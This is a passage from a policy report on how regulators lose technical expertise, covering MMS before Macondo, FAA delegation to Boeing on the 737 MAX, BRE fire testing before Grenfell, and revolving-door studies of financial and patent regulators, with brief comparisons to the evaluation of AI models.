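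The rules did not address one of the causes of the Macondo blowout, which was that the crew misread a failed negative-pressure test as a success. In this test, workers lower the pressure inside a well to see whether the cement keeps oil and gas out. MMS did not require the test or explain how to judge it, according to the Commission's chapter on regulatory failures, reprinted in *Here's the section from the National Commission report on the MMS failure* (2011). The agency had also given only a cursory review to BP's procedure for temporarily closing the well.

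The same chapter says responsibility for the gaps is "best not assigned to MMS alone". Under several administrations, the agency had tried to make companies manage their risks under a documented safety system, but industry objections delayed the rule until September 2010. The agency also dropped a plan to collect more data on accidents after the White House budget office sided with companies that complained about the cost. Reilly was harsher about the regulators. Government Executive's *Federal oil rig inspectors hit for lapses preceding BP spill* (2010) quotes him as saying they had "failed utterly to keep abreast" of deepwater technology.

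### Revenue and safety in one agency

MMS leased the seabed, collected the government's royalties and enforced safety. The law required it to develop offshore resources quickly and to protect workers and the environment. The Commission found that demand for revenue and pressure for faster permits had often pushed the agency to favour development. After a 2008 lease sale that included the Macondo site drew $3.7 billion in winning bids, Interior Secretary Dirk Kempthorne said the agency had "won the championship". The bids were almost 20 times the budget that MMS had requested for 1997.

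Later that year the department's inspector general reported that officials in one royalty programme had accepted gifts from oil company staff and used drugs with them. These officials handled revenue, not inspections.

Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the break-up of MMS within a month of the accident. By late 2011 the department had split it into the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management for leasing, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement for safety, and an office for revenue. The Commission called the plan a significant improvement but thought it left safety staff too exposed to pressure for more production. It wanted Congress to create an independent safety agency inside the department, led by someone whose fixed term would not end when a president left office. It proposed funding the agency through industry fees, which already funded several other regulators.

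### Higher pay, and the same trouble hiring

Congress did not create that independent agency, but a spending law for fiscal 2012 allowed the department to pay petroleum engineers, geologists and geophysicists in the Gulf region up to 25% above the normal minimum for their grade. Inspectors did not qualify. Some financial supervisors have much more freedom over pay, because they can set their own scales. Congress also increased the fees that companies pay for inspections, but the safety bureau (BSEE) still depended partly on yearly appropriations. In its budget request for 2013, it was still asking for money to complete its organisation.

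These changes did not solve the staffing problem. After the reorganisation, GAO found that the department still struggled to hire, retain and train staff, and that its ability to identify and evaluate risks remained limited. In E&E News' *‘Broken’ Interior agency struggles 10 years after Gulf spill*, current and former employees described a safety bureau of about 770 people, with key posts held by staff who had the wrong skills. Unhappy staff may be more willing to talk to reporters, but their complaint is consistent with GAO's findings.

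### The 2026 merger

On 10 July 2026 Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed an order that partly reversed the split by combining the leasing and safety bureaus in a new Marine Minerals Administration. The revenue office stays separate. The order, the Department of the Interior's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, says that the safety rules adopted since 2010 remain in force and that having two bureaus duplicated managers and computer systems. It also argues that the disaster's root causes were mainly failures by companies, not faults in how MMS was organised. The Commission put most of the blame on the companies too, but it also found that MMS's mixed duties had weakened the agency, and it asked for more separation.

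Jim Noe, an energy lawyer quoted in Holland & Knight's *Shrunken Offshore Energy Regulator Faces an Outsize Challenge* (2026), said the merger came from a long-discussed effort to improve efficiency, not from oil industry pressure. Former investigators of the old system warned that the merger could harm safety and environmental oversight (Stevenson, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*, 2026).

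The proposed staff cuts may damage expertise more than the merger itself. The administration wants to reduce the two bureaus' combined staff by 20%, and a House spending bill for 2027 would cut the safety bureau's budget by 11%, according to *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*, from Rep. Huffman's office. Burgum has pointed to the centralisation of communications, computing and personnel work, so some of the cuts might spare engineers and inspectors. There are also fewer sites to inspect. The department now oversees nearly 1,300 offshore structures, compared with the roughly 3,000 Gulf facilities the Board counted in 2010, though the two figures may not cover the same kinds of sites.

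It is unclear whether the special pay rates are still in force. The order does not mention them, but it transfers both bureaus' powers to the new body, so the merger would not by itself end them.

### Was the problem expertise or will?

Perhaps better engineers would have changed little, because the political leaders above MMS did not want strict enforcement. The agency did not act on expert warnings about blowout preventers. It could fine a company at most $35,000 per violation per day, while many facilities cost between $500,000 and $1 million a day to run. In 2009 it collected a total of $919,000 in penalties. Most inspectors the Board's investigators interviewed said companies often pressed them to report fewer violations, and 42% of those surveyed said headquarters gave them too little direction and support.

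Carrigan argues in *Reform in Real Time* that politicians and the public had long been coming to favour production over safety. The spill changed their views only briefly, and their attention had returned to encouraging exploration before BP capped the well. If Carrigan is right, the agency's priorities came largely from outside it, and reorganising it could not have done much to change them.

But this does not explain why inspectors needed company staff to explain the equipment, or why the department still struggled to hire and train people after separating safety from leasing. The long delay to the safety-management rule is a plausible case of regulatory capture under Carpenter and Moss's strict definition, since companies lobbied against the rule. Patton's missing instructions do not plausibly fit that definition, because there is no sign that any company asked MMS to leave the shear-ram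 data unread.

The two problems also made each other worse. Politicians who put production first had little reason to pay for more inspectors, and an agency short of expertise found it harder to argue with companies that called a rule unnecessary. Inspectors at a more independent safety agency could have stood by their decisions more easily, but they would still have needed training to recognize an unsafe blowout preventer.

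## Aircraft and building materials: what happens when testing is handed to industry

Inspectors at the Minerals Management Service often needed oil company staff to explain the equipment, but still carried out the inspections themselves. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) goes further and authorises employees of Boeing and other manufacturers to approve parts of their employers' aircraft on its behalf. Something similar happened with building materials in Britain after 1997, when the government privatised the laboratory that tested how they burn. The laboratory then had to earn fees from customers, including the companies that made the materials.

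Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. A fire at Grenfell Tower in London killed 72 people in June 2017. Both disasters led to long investigations of what officials had delegated and how much of it they still understood.

### How Boeing's employees came to act for the FAA

Before a manufacturer can sell a new airliner in the United States, it needs a type certificate from the FAA confirming that the design meets federal safety rules. The law lets the FAA delegate much of the checking to qualified private individuals, and the agency has done so for more than 50 years. These delegates carry out examinations, inspections and tests, but the FAA remains responsible for the certificate.

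There is a good case for delegation. A manufacturer's engineers know its aircraft in far more detail than anyone in government, and the FAA would need many more staff to repeat their work. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a team from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, notes that most authorities worldwide delegate in this way. Delegation should also give the FAA's own engineers more time for designs that are new or critical to safety.

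The FAA used to appoint delegates individually, and each had a contact at the agency who oversaw their work. Under a system set up in 2005 and fully introduced in 2009, it instead authorises a company, and an experienced company such as Boeing chooses and manages its own delegates. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), based on an 18-month investigation by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, explains that Boeing managers and advisers now stood between the delegates and the FAA's specialists. This was partly deliberate, because the specialists had been receiving too many questions, but it also meant that the specialists heard less about the delegates' concerns.

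A former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems told the Seattle Times that delegates used to expect to lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would. The engineer may have overestimated that danger, since the FAA has rarely removed delegates and once took more than three years to remove one. But in a survey that Boeing ran in 2016, under the new system, 39% of the delegates who responded perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

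### One overseer for every 33 delegates

The FAA's office for overseeing Boeing had 45 employees to supervise about 1,500 company delegates. The Joint Authorities Technical Review counted 24 engineers among the 45, only six of them senior. *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight* (Gates, 2021) gives slightly different figures of 47 staff, including 25 engineers or technical project managers. The engineers also had to certify the work the FAA had not delegated. Each of Boeing's aircraft programmes had two FAA technical staff, some of them new engineers with little experience of judging whether an aircraft was safe to fly.

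The ratio alone does not show that the office was too small, because overseers are not supposed to repeat every check, and FAA pilots and training specialists from other offices also worked on the MAX. But the Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that staff shortages might have left too few FAA specialists involved, and that some engineers had limited knowledge of key technical aspects of the aircraft. In 2015 the Transportation Department's inspector general had found that the FAA had no thorough way to work out how many overseers it needed. The overseers' findings often concerned paperwork errors rather than dangers.

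In a safety survey in 2019 or 2020, one FAA employee compared dealing with Boeing to "showing up to a knife fight with Nerf weapons". Only a quarter of the staff surveyed responded, and people with complaints may have been more likely to respond.

In 2013, the FAA delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it certified the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87%. Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* reports that these included the plans covering MCAS, the software involved in both crashes. Such a high share was not unusual, as four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft in 2018.

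### How the FAA lost track of MCAS

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it less stable in some situations. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor showed that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down. In both crashes a sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

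The original version of MCAS worked only at higher speeds, in conditions that airline passengers rarely experience, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the MAX handled badly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing's managers approved a version that also worked at those speeds and could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees. MCAS still relied on one sensor at a time, although the version on Boeing's military tanker used at least two and could move the stabiliser only once per activation.

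Only some of the FAA's staff learned of the change before the first crash.

| FAA office | Its main job on the MAX | When it learned of the redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing oversight office | Certifying the design and supervising delegates | After the first crash |
| Aircraft Evaluation Group | Deciding what training pilots needed | After the first crash |
| Seattle certification office | Checking the aircraft's handling in flight tests | During testing in 2016 |

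The FAA's test pilots knew about the redesign because it affected their tests, but their office did not tell the other FAA offices. On the day Boeing's managers approved the redesign, the company's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether the Boeing pilot knew.

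Boeing also made MCAS look less important than it was. In 2013 its employees agreed to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to an existing system called speed trim. In their record of the meeting, they warned that emphasising a new function might have a "greater certification and training impact". A delegate, who was supposed to represent the FAA, approved the plan. Several delegates also knew that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake in a simulator, and had found the result "catastrophic". They did not tell the FAA, because no rule specifically required it.

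The FAA still had formal control over the main safety analysis covering MCAS when Boeing made the system more powerful in March 2016, so delegation does not fully explain why the agency missed the redesign. It had decided in April 2015 to keep approval of that analysis for itself, and it delegated the approval only in December 2016. For the roughly nine months between the redesign and the delegation, the FAA office overseeing Boeing did not know how much MCAS had changed. In January 2017 the FAA sent back another safety analysis for corrections and let Boeing approve the corrected version.

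Even when FAA engineers approved a document themselves, they could still depend on Boeing for everything they knew about its subject. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had not updated its certification plans to show the redesign and had spread the description of MCAS across several documents. The FAA received a summary of the hazard analysis too late to influence the design, and the summary left out important assumptions.

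The review team thought that if FAA engineers had fully understood MCAS, they would probably have asked for an "issue paper", a separate study of an unusual feature. The FAA's files list 88 issue papers on the MAX, but none specifically about MCAS. The team believed one would probably have identified the danger that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the tail surface that pilots use to raise and lower the nose.

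### Was the FAA too weak, or did Boeing hide too much?

Investigators and politicians disagreed about how much of this was the FAA's fault. Boeing told the committee that it had informed the FAA of the system's wider range many times. The committee's senior Republicans said in a statement carried by AJOT that the FAA had followed its process, but that some of the assumptions behind its decisions needed to be re-examined. Republicans called the Democratic staff's report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*.

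The DOT Office of Inspector General (2020), the Transportation Department's watchdog, first compiled a timeline of the certification. According to Courthouse News, one of its main findings was that the engineers responsible for certifying the aircraft had not learned of the changes to MCAS, even though FAA flight-test staff had. In February 2021 the office agreed that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, but found that weaknesses in that process had led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. It also found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments until after the first accident.

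Having more engineers would not necessarily have helped the FAA notice a change that Boeing left out of the documents. But engineers who worked closely with the designers would have had more chances to hear about it and more experience in judging which changes to ask about. The FAA needed both better information and more people who could recognise its importance.

The FAA has also set aside necessary expertise that it had. Michael Collins, a former FAA engineer, testified that during the certification of Boeing's 787, an FAA colleague proposed enclosing its lithium batteries in a steel container. Managers did not support the proposal and left the decision to Boeing's delegates, who decided that the batteries met the rules without a container. After two battery incidents in January 2013, the FAA grounded the 787 and then required a steel container. Delegation had let managers avoid a disagreement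 with Boeing that their own expert was prepared to have.

### The 2020 law and the door-plug accident

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but gave the FAA more control over it. The FAA must approve the individuals a company chooses as delegates, and companies face penalties for interfering with their work. Manufacturers must disclose more about systems that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the pilot. The FAA must also review critical design features and the assumptions behind them before it delegates decisions about them.

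The law addressed several of the failures in the MCAS case, but carrying it out required experienced engineers whom the FAA lacked. Two months later, the DOT Office of Inspector General said it was still unclear whether the FAA could identify future high-risk problems among Boeing's delegates, or whether the delegates were independent enough, and made 14 recommendations. AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021) noted that the FAA had already addressed many of the deficiencies. The Inspector General's website still lists two recommendations as open, including one to update the rule under which manufacturers certify new versions of old designs, such as the MAX, the twelfth new version of an aircraft first certified in 1967.

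Senate Commerce Committee staff reported that Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests while the agency was deciding whether the MAX could fly again. The tests measured how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

The 2020 law also created an expert panel to review Boeing's safety culture and its system of delegates. The panel conducted more than 250 interviews, and its report, which the FAA published in early 2024, contained 27 findings and 53 recommendations. Some interviewees, including delegates, doubted that Boeing's reporting systems would protect employees from retaliation for raising safety concerns.

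On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX shortly after take-off, but nobody died. Boeing had delivered the aircraft about two months earlier (DOT Office of Inspector General, 2024). The cause was a manufacturing error, not a design fault like MCAS. Workers had removed the panel, known as a door plug, during a factory repair, and the aircraft left without the four bolts that should have held the panel in place. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, mainly blamed Boeing's poor training, guidance and supervision of its workers. It said the FAA's ineffective audits and enforcement also contributed, because the agency had not made Boeing fix repeated problems with how it recorded the removal of parts.

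The FAA's head, Mike Whitaker, later acknowledged that the agency had been too hands-off and had relied too much on paperwork audits. The FAA sent more inspectors to Boeing's factories and limited production of the 737 MAX to 38 aircraft a month.

By the start of 2026, Boeing had regained roughly half of its authority to issue airworthiness certificates, which confirm that each finished aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly. The FAA had stopped letting Boeing issue these certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In September 2025, it decided that Boeing and FAA inspectors would issue them in alternate weeks, and in October it raised the 737 MAX production limit to 42 a month.

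The FAA argued that sharing the work would give its inspectors more time to watch aircraft being built. This is reasonable, since an inspector on the factory floor can notice a missing bolt before the cabin wall hides it. But the argument depends on the FAA using the freed time for inspections instead of saving the money.

### The laboratory that had to find customers

Britain's Building Research Establishment (BRE) began as a government laboratory in 1921. It studied building materials, tested how they behaved in fires, investigated serious fires and advised the ministry responsible for building rules. In 1997 the government transferred it to a non-profit foundation with members from across the construction industry. The government still commissioned work from BRE but no longer employed its scientists. BRE came to depend more on fees for testing and certification.

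Many of these fees came from manufacturers. A company that wanted to sell insulation for tall buildings could pay BRE to build a large section of wall containing the product and set fire to it. If the wall failed, the company could change the design and pay for another test. It didn't have to publish the failure or tell the ministry. BRE therefore had information about dangerous products that it could not freely share, and a financial reason to keep their manufacturers as customers.

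The Grenfell Tower Inquiry, led by the retired judge Martin Moore-Bick, described a serious failure of such testing in its final report of September 2024. Early in 2014, a wall containing insulation made by Celotex failed a fire test at BRE. In May, Celotex added fire-resisting magnesium oxide boards at critical points in the wall, and it passed. The test report did not mention the boards, and Celotex used the result to market the insulation for tall buildings. The Inquiry concluded that BRE had been complicit in the arrangement. Contractors later installed the insulation at Grenfell Tower.

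The Inquiry found that weaknesses in BRE's testing and record-keeping had left it open to manipulation by dishonest manufacturers. It also found that BRE had sometimes prioritised keeping its customers over rigorous testing and public safety.

Privatisation cannot explain all of this. The Inquiry criticised BRE's work on the fire safety of external walls from 1991 onwards, and BRE did not leave government until 1997. Its owner after that was a non-profit foundation, so shareholders were not demanding higher profits. But BRE still had to pay its staff, and manufacturers could take their business elsewhere if they thought it was too strict.

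### A ministry with one main fire expert

The ministry needed its own specialists more after 1997, because it had to decide what to ask BRE and whether to trust the answers. Instead, one fairly junior civil servant, who had previously worked at BRE, came to have most of the daily responsibility for the fire-safety rules and the official guidance on them. The official told the Inquiry that they had become a "single point of failure" in the department. The Inquiry found that senior managers had given this person too much freedom and too little supervision.

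The ministry also failed to act on results it already had. In 2001 BRE tested aluminium panels with a polyethylene core for the government, and they burned violently. The government neither published the result nor tightened the rules. The official guidance continued to accept Class 0, a rating based on small-scale tests of a product's surface, which are a poor guide to how a complete wall will burn. Panels of the same general type as those BRE tested covered Grenfell Tower when it burned in 2017.

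The Inquiry found that BRE's reports on earlier cladding fires, including Knowsley Heights in 1991 and Garnock Court in 1999, had missed important causes and given the ministry a false impression that the rules were working. A ministry with several experienced fire engineers might have questioned those reports. The ministry had also limited the advice it asked BRE for, so BRE was not solely responsible for the gaps.

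Political decisions mattered at least as much as lost expertise. After a fire killed six people at Lakanal House in London in 2009, a coroner asked the government to review its fire-safety guidance. The government was then trying to reduce regulation, and the Inquiry found that this policy so dominated the ministry's thinking that officials ignored or delayed even matters affecting people's lives. The ministry did not need more scientists to understand that the panels in the 2001 test had burned violently, but a larger specialist team could have made sure that new ministers and officials knew about the result, and would have been harder to ignore than one junior official.

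Public inspection also failed to prevent the mistakes at Grenfell Tower. The local council's inspectors approved the refurbishment, although developers could often choose private inspectors for such work. The Inquiry criticised the council's checks and warned that private inspectors had a commercial interest in pleasing the developers who hired them.

### The Building Safety Regulator's shortage of specialists

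Parliament created the Building Safety Regulator in 2022 as part of the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator. In October 2023 the new regulator took over the approval of residential buildings in England that are at least 18 metres or seven storeys high. Developers could no longer choose who checked these buildings and needed the new regulator's approval before starting construction.

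The regulator had strong legal powers but few specialists of its own. For each application it assembled a team of building inspectors, fire engineers and structural engineers, many of them from councils or private firms. Those councils and firms had their own work and were short of the same specialists. The regulator was supposed to decide on new buildings within 12 weeks, but in 2025 decisions commonly took eight months or more. The delays held up new homes and some work to remove dangerous cladding.

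Staff shortages were only one cause. The regulator said many applications did not show how the building would meet the rules, while developers complained that its guidance was unclear. Both explanations are plausible in the first years of a demanding new system. In June 2025 the government announced new leadership, more than 100 extra staff and a faster process that relied more on the regulator's own specialists. In January 2026 it moved the regulator out of the Health and Safety Executive and into a separate public body.

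The regulator can hire 100 people without increasing the national supply of experienced fire engineers. If it recruits them from councils, the councils may be left short instead. Training new specialists takes years, so Britain is likely to feel the effects of neglecting this work for some time after changing the law.

The government has not fully reversed its decision to leave testing to others. The Inquiry recommended a single construction regulator whose duties would include testing and certifying building products. In February 2025 the government agreed to create the regulator but declined to have it test or certify products, arguing that a body that certified products would have a conflict of interest in policing them. The concern is fair because officials may be reluctant to admit that their own certificate was wrong. But a regulator that never tests products will need another way to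 give its staff practical experience of how tests work and how manufacturers can manipulate them.

### What delegation does to the ability to check

Delegation saves staff at first because the officials who supervise it have usually done the testing themselves. They know which calculations tend to be wrong and what a suspicious result looks like. When they retire, their successors may have spent their careers reading other people's reports. The public body then has fewer staff who know how to check the work, although it still has the right to do so.

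A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a company's own checkers miss 20% of serious faults. The regulator catches a missed fault only if its staff choose the right item to review, with probability s, and then recognise the fault, with probability r. The share of serious faults that escape both is

0.2 × (1 − s × r)

The figures below are invented, but they allow a comparison between regulators that review different amounts of work with different levels of skill.

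| Regulator | Chooses the right item (s) | Recognises the fault (r) | Faults that escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled staff review everything | 100% | 80% | 4% |
| Skilled staff review the riskiest fifth | 90% | 80% | about 6% |
| Less skilled staff review a random fifth | 20% | 40% | about 18% |
| No review | 0% | n/a | 20% |

Skilled staff can delegate four-fifths of the work with little loss of safety, because they know which parts to check themselves. Less skilled staff who review the remaining fifth achieve almost nothing. A regulator can therefore delegate safely for years and then become much less effective as its staff lose skill, even if it delegates no more than before. The calculation assumes that the company's checkers work equally carefully in every case. If they become less careful when they know nobody can check their work, the regulator's loss of skill does more damage than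 calculated.

In February 2017, a month before the FAA certified the MAX, FAA engineers' unions objected to a plan to move staff from checking designs early to auditing them after certification. They warned that late audits were unlikely to find unsafe features. The unions had an interest in protecting their members' jobs, but problems with the MAX soon gave their warning some support.

Defenders of delegation can point to decades of success. American airlines had only one passenger death from 2010 to 2018, while manufacturers did most of the certification work on their own aircraft. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that even extensive delegation does not in itself compromise safety if the FAA is adequately engaged and supervises it properly, and it did not call for an end to the practice.

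The safety record is strong evidence that delegation can work, but weaker evidence that the FAA's later version worked. Better pilot training, air traffic control and engines also made flying safer. Many of the aircraft in service before 2018 were designs that the FAA had certified under the older system, in which it appointed the delegates itself. The House committee argued that the good record had made the FAA and Boeing complacent.

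The aviation evidence suggests that delegation works under these conditions:

- The regulator keeps decisions about new and safety-critical features for its own staff, and the company has to tell it when a familiar feature changes. MCAS failed on both points.
- Enough of the regulator's engineers still do certification work themselves, so that they can choose what to review and understand what they find.
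- Delegates answer to the regulator as well as to their employer, can speak to its engineers directly and do not risk their careers by reporting a problem.
- Failures become public. Independent investigators publish the causes of air crashes, and every airline and manufacturer can learn from them.

British fire testing met few of these conditions. Manufacturers could keep failed tests secret, the ministry had hardly anyone who could question BRE's methods, and BRE's staff depended on customers for their income. Serious cladding fires were also rare enough for officials to believe the rules were working. The same conditions would apply to private evaluators of AI models, and to the outside experts the European Commission can hire to test them.

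Keeping enough engineers in certification work is probably the hardest condition to maintain, because it looks wasteful while everything is going well. When an FAA engineer repeats a Boeing calculation and gets the same answer, that aircraft is no safer, but the practice may help the engineer notice a later error. The FAA cannot quickly gain that experience after a crash.

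## Financial supervisors: what staff moves to industry do to supervision

People who have learned to check an industry's work are valuable to that industry. Researchers have studied the resulting revolving door most closely in finance, where they can use court records, online CVs and share prices to track careers and measure results. Most of these studies test for favouritism towards future employers, which is a separate harm from the loss of expertise.

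### Two predictions about officials who hope to leave

An official who wants a job in the industry might go easy on it to avoid annoying potential employers, even without an explicit bargain. Economists call this rent seeking or a quid pro quo.

The opposite prediction is that the official becomes stricter. Firms that face complicated rules want to hire people who understand them, and an official can gain and demonstrate that understanding by winning difficult cases. Economists call this the human capital or "schooling" hypothesis. The same incentive may also lead officials to favour needlessly complex rules that make their knowledge more valuable.

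The effect of a move to industry depends largely on what the employer wants. A firm that defends clients in court needs a good litigator, while a company looking for a lobbyist wants someone with friends in government. The concern about Matt Clifford's move to Anthropic was over his government connections.

### Tougher lawyers at the SEC

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces American securities law, and its lawyers often leave for private firms that defend companies against it. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) traces the careers of 336 SEC lawyers named in the court records of 284 civil cases over false accounting between 1990 and 2007. By the end of the study, 31% of them had joined private law firms. The paper then compares the severity of the cases by the damages the SEC collected, whether prosecutors also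 brought criminal proceedings, and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive.

SEC lawyers who later joined law firms won larger damages in cases that involved damages, but their cases did not differ in how often they led to criminal proceedings or charges against the chief executive. The results were clearer for lawyers who joined firms that often defended clients against the SEC. If the future employer had defended one more case in the sample, damages were 28% higher, criminal proceedings 6.8% more likely and charges against the chief executive 7.4% more likely. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that SEC lawyers widely did favours for future employers.

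Talent might explain the result, since the best lawyers may both win more and receive more job offers. The result held after controlling for education, experience and the likelihood of leaving, but these controls measure talent only roughly. deHaan and colleagues argue that the explanation may not matter for policy, since the penalties are tougher either way. It matters for technical capacity, though, because if talent is the reason, the SEC was losing its best litigators.

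However, among lawyers who joined specialist defence firms, those based in Washington, close to senior SEC officials, were more lenient on some measures. So were those whose new firms already employed many former SEC staff. Contacts may have been worth more in these jobs.

The study covers only cases the SEC decided to bring, so it would miss any investigation the agency dropped as a favour. In The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*, Michael Smallberg of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, accepted the findings but said his group had found former SEC employees contacting the agency long before investigations reached court.

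### Bank regulators who leave sooner

In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) studied a much larger group, using CVs from a professional networking website for about 34,000 current and former employees of federal and state banking regulators. They compared moves into and out of regulation with the number of severe enforcement orders, such as orders to stop a dangerous practice, in each state and year.

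More regulators moved to industry when enforcement was intense, although the number of people entering regulation rose by more. If banks rewarded leniency with jobs, fewer regulators should have moved in those periods. The finding fits the schooling hypothesis, since strict enforcement makes banks need people who understand the rules. But the data show only overall movements, so they could hide individual favours, and the authors call the test somewhat naïve.

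Their findings on length of service are more directly relevant to technical capacity. About 88% of people who entered regulation in 1988 stayed at least three years, compared with 64% of those who entered two decades later. Assuming each group lost a constant share of its remaining staff every year, that share rose from about 4% to about 14%. The trend may be somewhat exaggerated, because people often leave brief jobs from decades ago off their CVs, but this would not explain the additional finding that better-educated staff left sooner.

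More regulators also left for the private sector during economic booms. Banks tend to take on new risks then, so supervisors may lose experienced staff just when they need them to question those risks.

### Safer firms after hiring a former regulator

Shive and Forster (2017), in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, studied the firms that hire former regulators, using the career histories of financial executives from 2001 to 2015. These executives included former staff of the SEC, the Federal Reserve and several other regulators. A firm's share price rose by an average of 0.6%, after adjusting for the industry, on the day it announced hiring a former regulator.

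Firms became less risky after hiring a former regulator, although investors might have expected the new hire to obtain favours. In the quarter after the hire, firm-specific share-price volatility fell by about 7.5% of its average. The firms borrowed less, and those with former regulators were more likely to have a chief risk officer and a risk committee. Shive and Forster found no similar effect when a firm hired an executive without regulatory experience, or a former official of an agency that did not regulate it.

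They also found little sign that regulators imposed fewer penalties or lower fines in the two years before or after the hire. They could see only public enforcement, and concluded that any favours were "not flagrant". A firm that had already decided to reduce its risks might also hire a former regulator to help, in which case the hire would not have caused the reduction. Either way, some of the expertise that leaves a supervisor may make one firm safer, but the supervisor can no longer use it to examine other firms.

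### Patent examiners and the firms that hire them

The clearest evidence of favouritism comes from outside finance. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) analyses more than a million applications to the US Patent and Trademark Office. The office's examiners decide whether to grant patents, and many later join the law firms that file applications for inventors.

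The patent office assigns applications to examiners more or less at random within each technical field. Tabakovic and Wollmann could therefore compare how the same examiner treated different law firms, with little risk that the examiner had picked easy applications from firms they liked. They found that examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to firms that later hired them.

Perhaps these examiners just admired the firms' work, or firms offered jobs to examiners who happened to have approved their applications. Several further tests make both explanations less likely:

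- Examiners also granted 6.2% to 11% more patents to other law firms in the same postal district as their future employer. These firms might have offered them a job but did not hire them.
- The effect was strongest in years when firms were hiring.
- Examiners who later left favoured firms near their old university, where they were more likely to find work. Those who stayed at the patent office did not.
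- Later patents cited the affected patents 21% to 27% less often, which suggests that the examiners had approved weaker inventions.

This evidence does not prove that anyone made an explicit deal, since an unspoken understanding would produce the same pattern. Most of the examiners were junior staff who left after a few years, so senior bank supervisors may behave differently.

### How the findings fit together

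Tabakovic and Wollmann compared each examiner's decisions about different firms, while deHaan and colleagues compared lawyers with one another. An examiner can be stricter than a colleague overall and still favour a future employer. For example, an examiner who plans to leave might approve six of ten applications from a future employer and 45 of 90 from other firms, or 51 out of 100, while a colleague who plans to stay approves 55 out of 100.

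SEC enforcement is also more visible than patent examination. An SEC case usually involves several lawyers, a judge and sometimes press attention, so leniency is risky and a tough result is good publicity. A patent examiner makes many small decisions that few people notice. A supervisor has to approve them, but Tabakovic and Wollmann describe this approval as mostly a "rubber stamp". Confidential tests of unreleased AI models are closer to patent examination in this respect, because outsiders rarely see enough to question a lenient judgement.

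Staff who come from industry can remain loyal to their former employers. McCombs School of Business' *Revolving Doors Weaken SEC Oversight* describes research by Matthew Kubic and Sara Toynbee, which found that SEC staff who review companies' accounts were less likely to flag errors at companies audited by their own former accounting firms. deHaan and colleagues found no such effect among SEC lawyers who had come from law firms, but their sample was small. McCombs' *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?* reports that old loyalties weaken the longer reviewers stay at the agency. High turnover could therefore increase favouritism as well as reduce experience, since it leaves more of the work to people who have just come from industry.

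### The SEC's staffing crisis

None of these studies measures what an agency can no longer do after its staff leave, but the SEC's experience in the 1990s gives some idea. According to *Pay Parity Implementation*, a 2002 SEC report to Congress, more than 1,300 people, over 40% of the staff, had left in four years. In the New York office, 65% of the lawyers had been there for less than three years.

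The SEC tried to inspect every investment adviser and fund company once every five years. Examiners who left in 1999 had stayed an average of 1.9 years, so few of them could have inspected the same firm twice. The SEC was arguing for higher pay, so it had reason to stress its difficulties, but its turnover was well above the government average.

| Annual turnover | 1996 | 1998 | 2000 | 2001 | 2004 | 2005 |
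|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC, all staff | 9.5% | 12.5% | 13.8% | 8.5% | 6.3% | 7.5% |
| SEC lawyers | 11.3% | 15.2% | 17.5% | 9.9% | n/a | n/a |
| Whole federal government | 7.0% | 7.1% | 6.8% | 6.4% | n/a | n/a |

The figures for 2004 and 2005 come from *A Few Highlights of the SEC’s 2005 Annual Report* (2005) and may use a slightly different definition.

### Leaving the general pay scale

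In a 2001 survey of current and former SEC staff, GAO found that inadequate pay was the main reason people left. The SEC did not expect to match law firms, which were offering its senior lawyers $185,000 to $250,000, but it had more trouble accepting that staff at other government supervisors earned up to 40% more than its own.

That gap came from the Financial Institutions Reform, Recovery, and Enforcement Act of 1989, which Congress passed after hundreds of savings banks had failed. The act freed several banking agencies from the general federal pay scale. GAO's *Financial Regulators* (2007) notes that Congress also required certain financial regulators to seek to keep their pay and benefits comparable, which limits how far they can outbid one another for staff.

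The SEC had tried a smaller remedy in 1992, when it began paying experienced lawyers and accountants about 10% extra. Turnover fell for a time, but from 1994 most federal employees received annual rises linked to local pay. Staff on the SEC's special rates could not receive these rises as well, so their advantage gradually disappeared.

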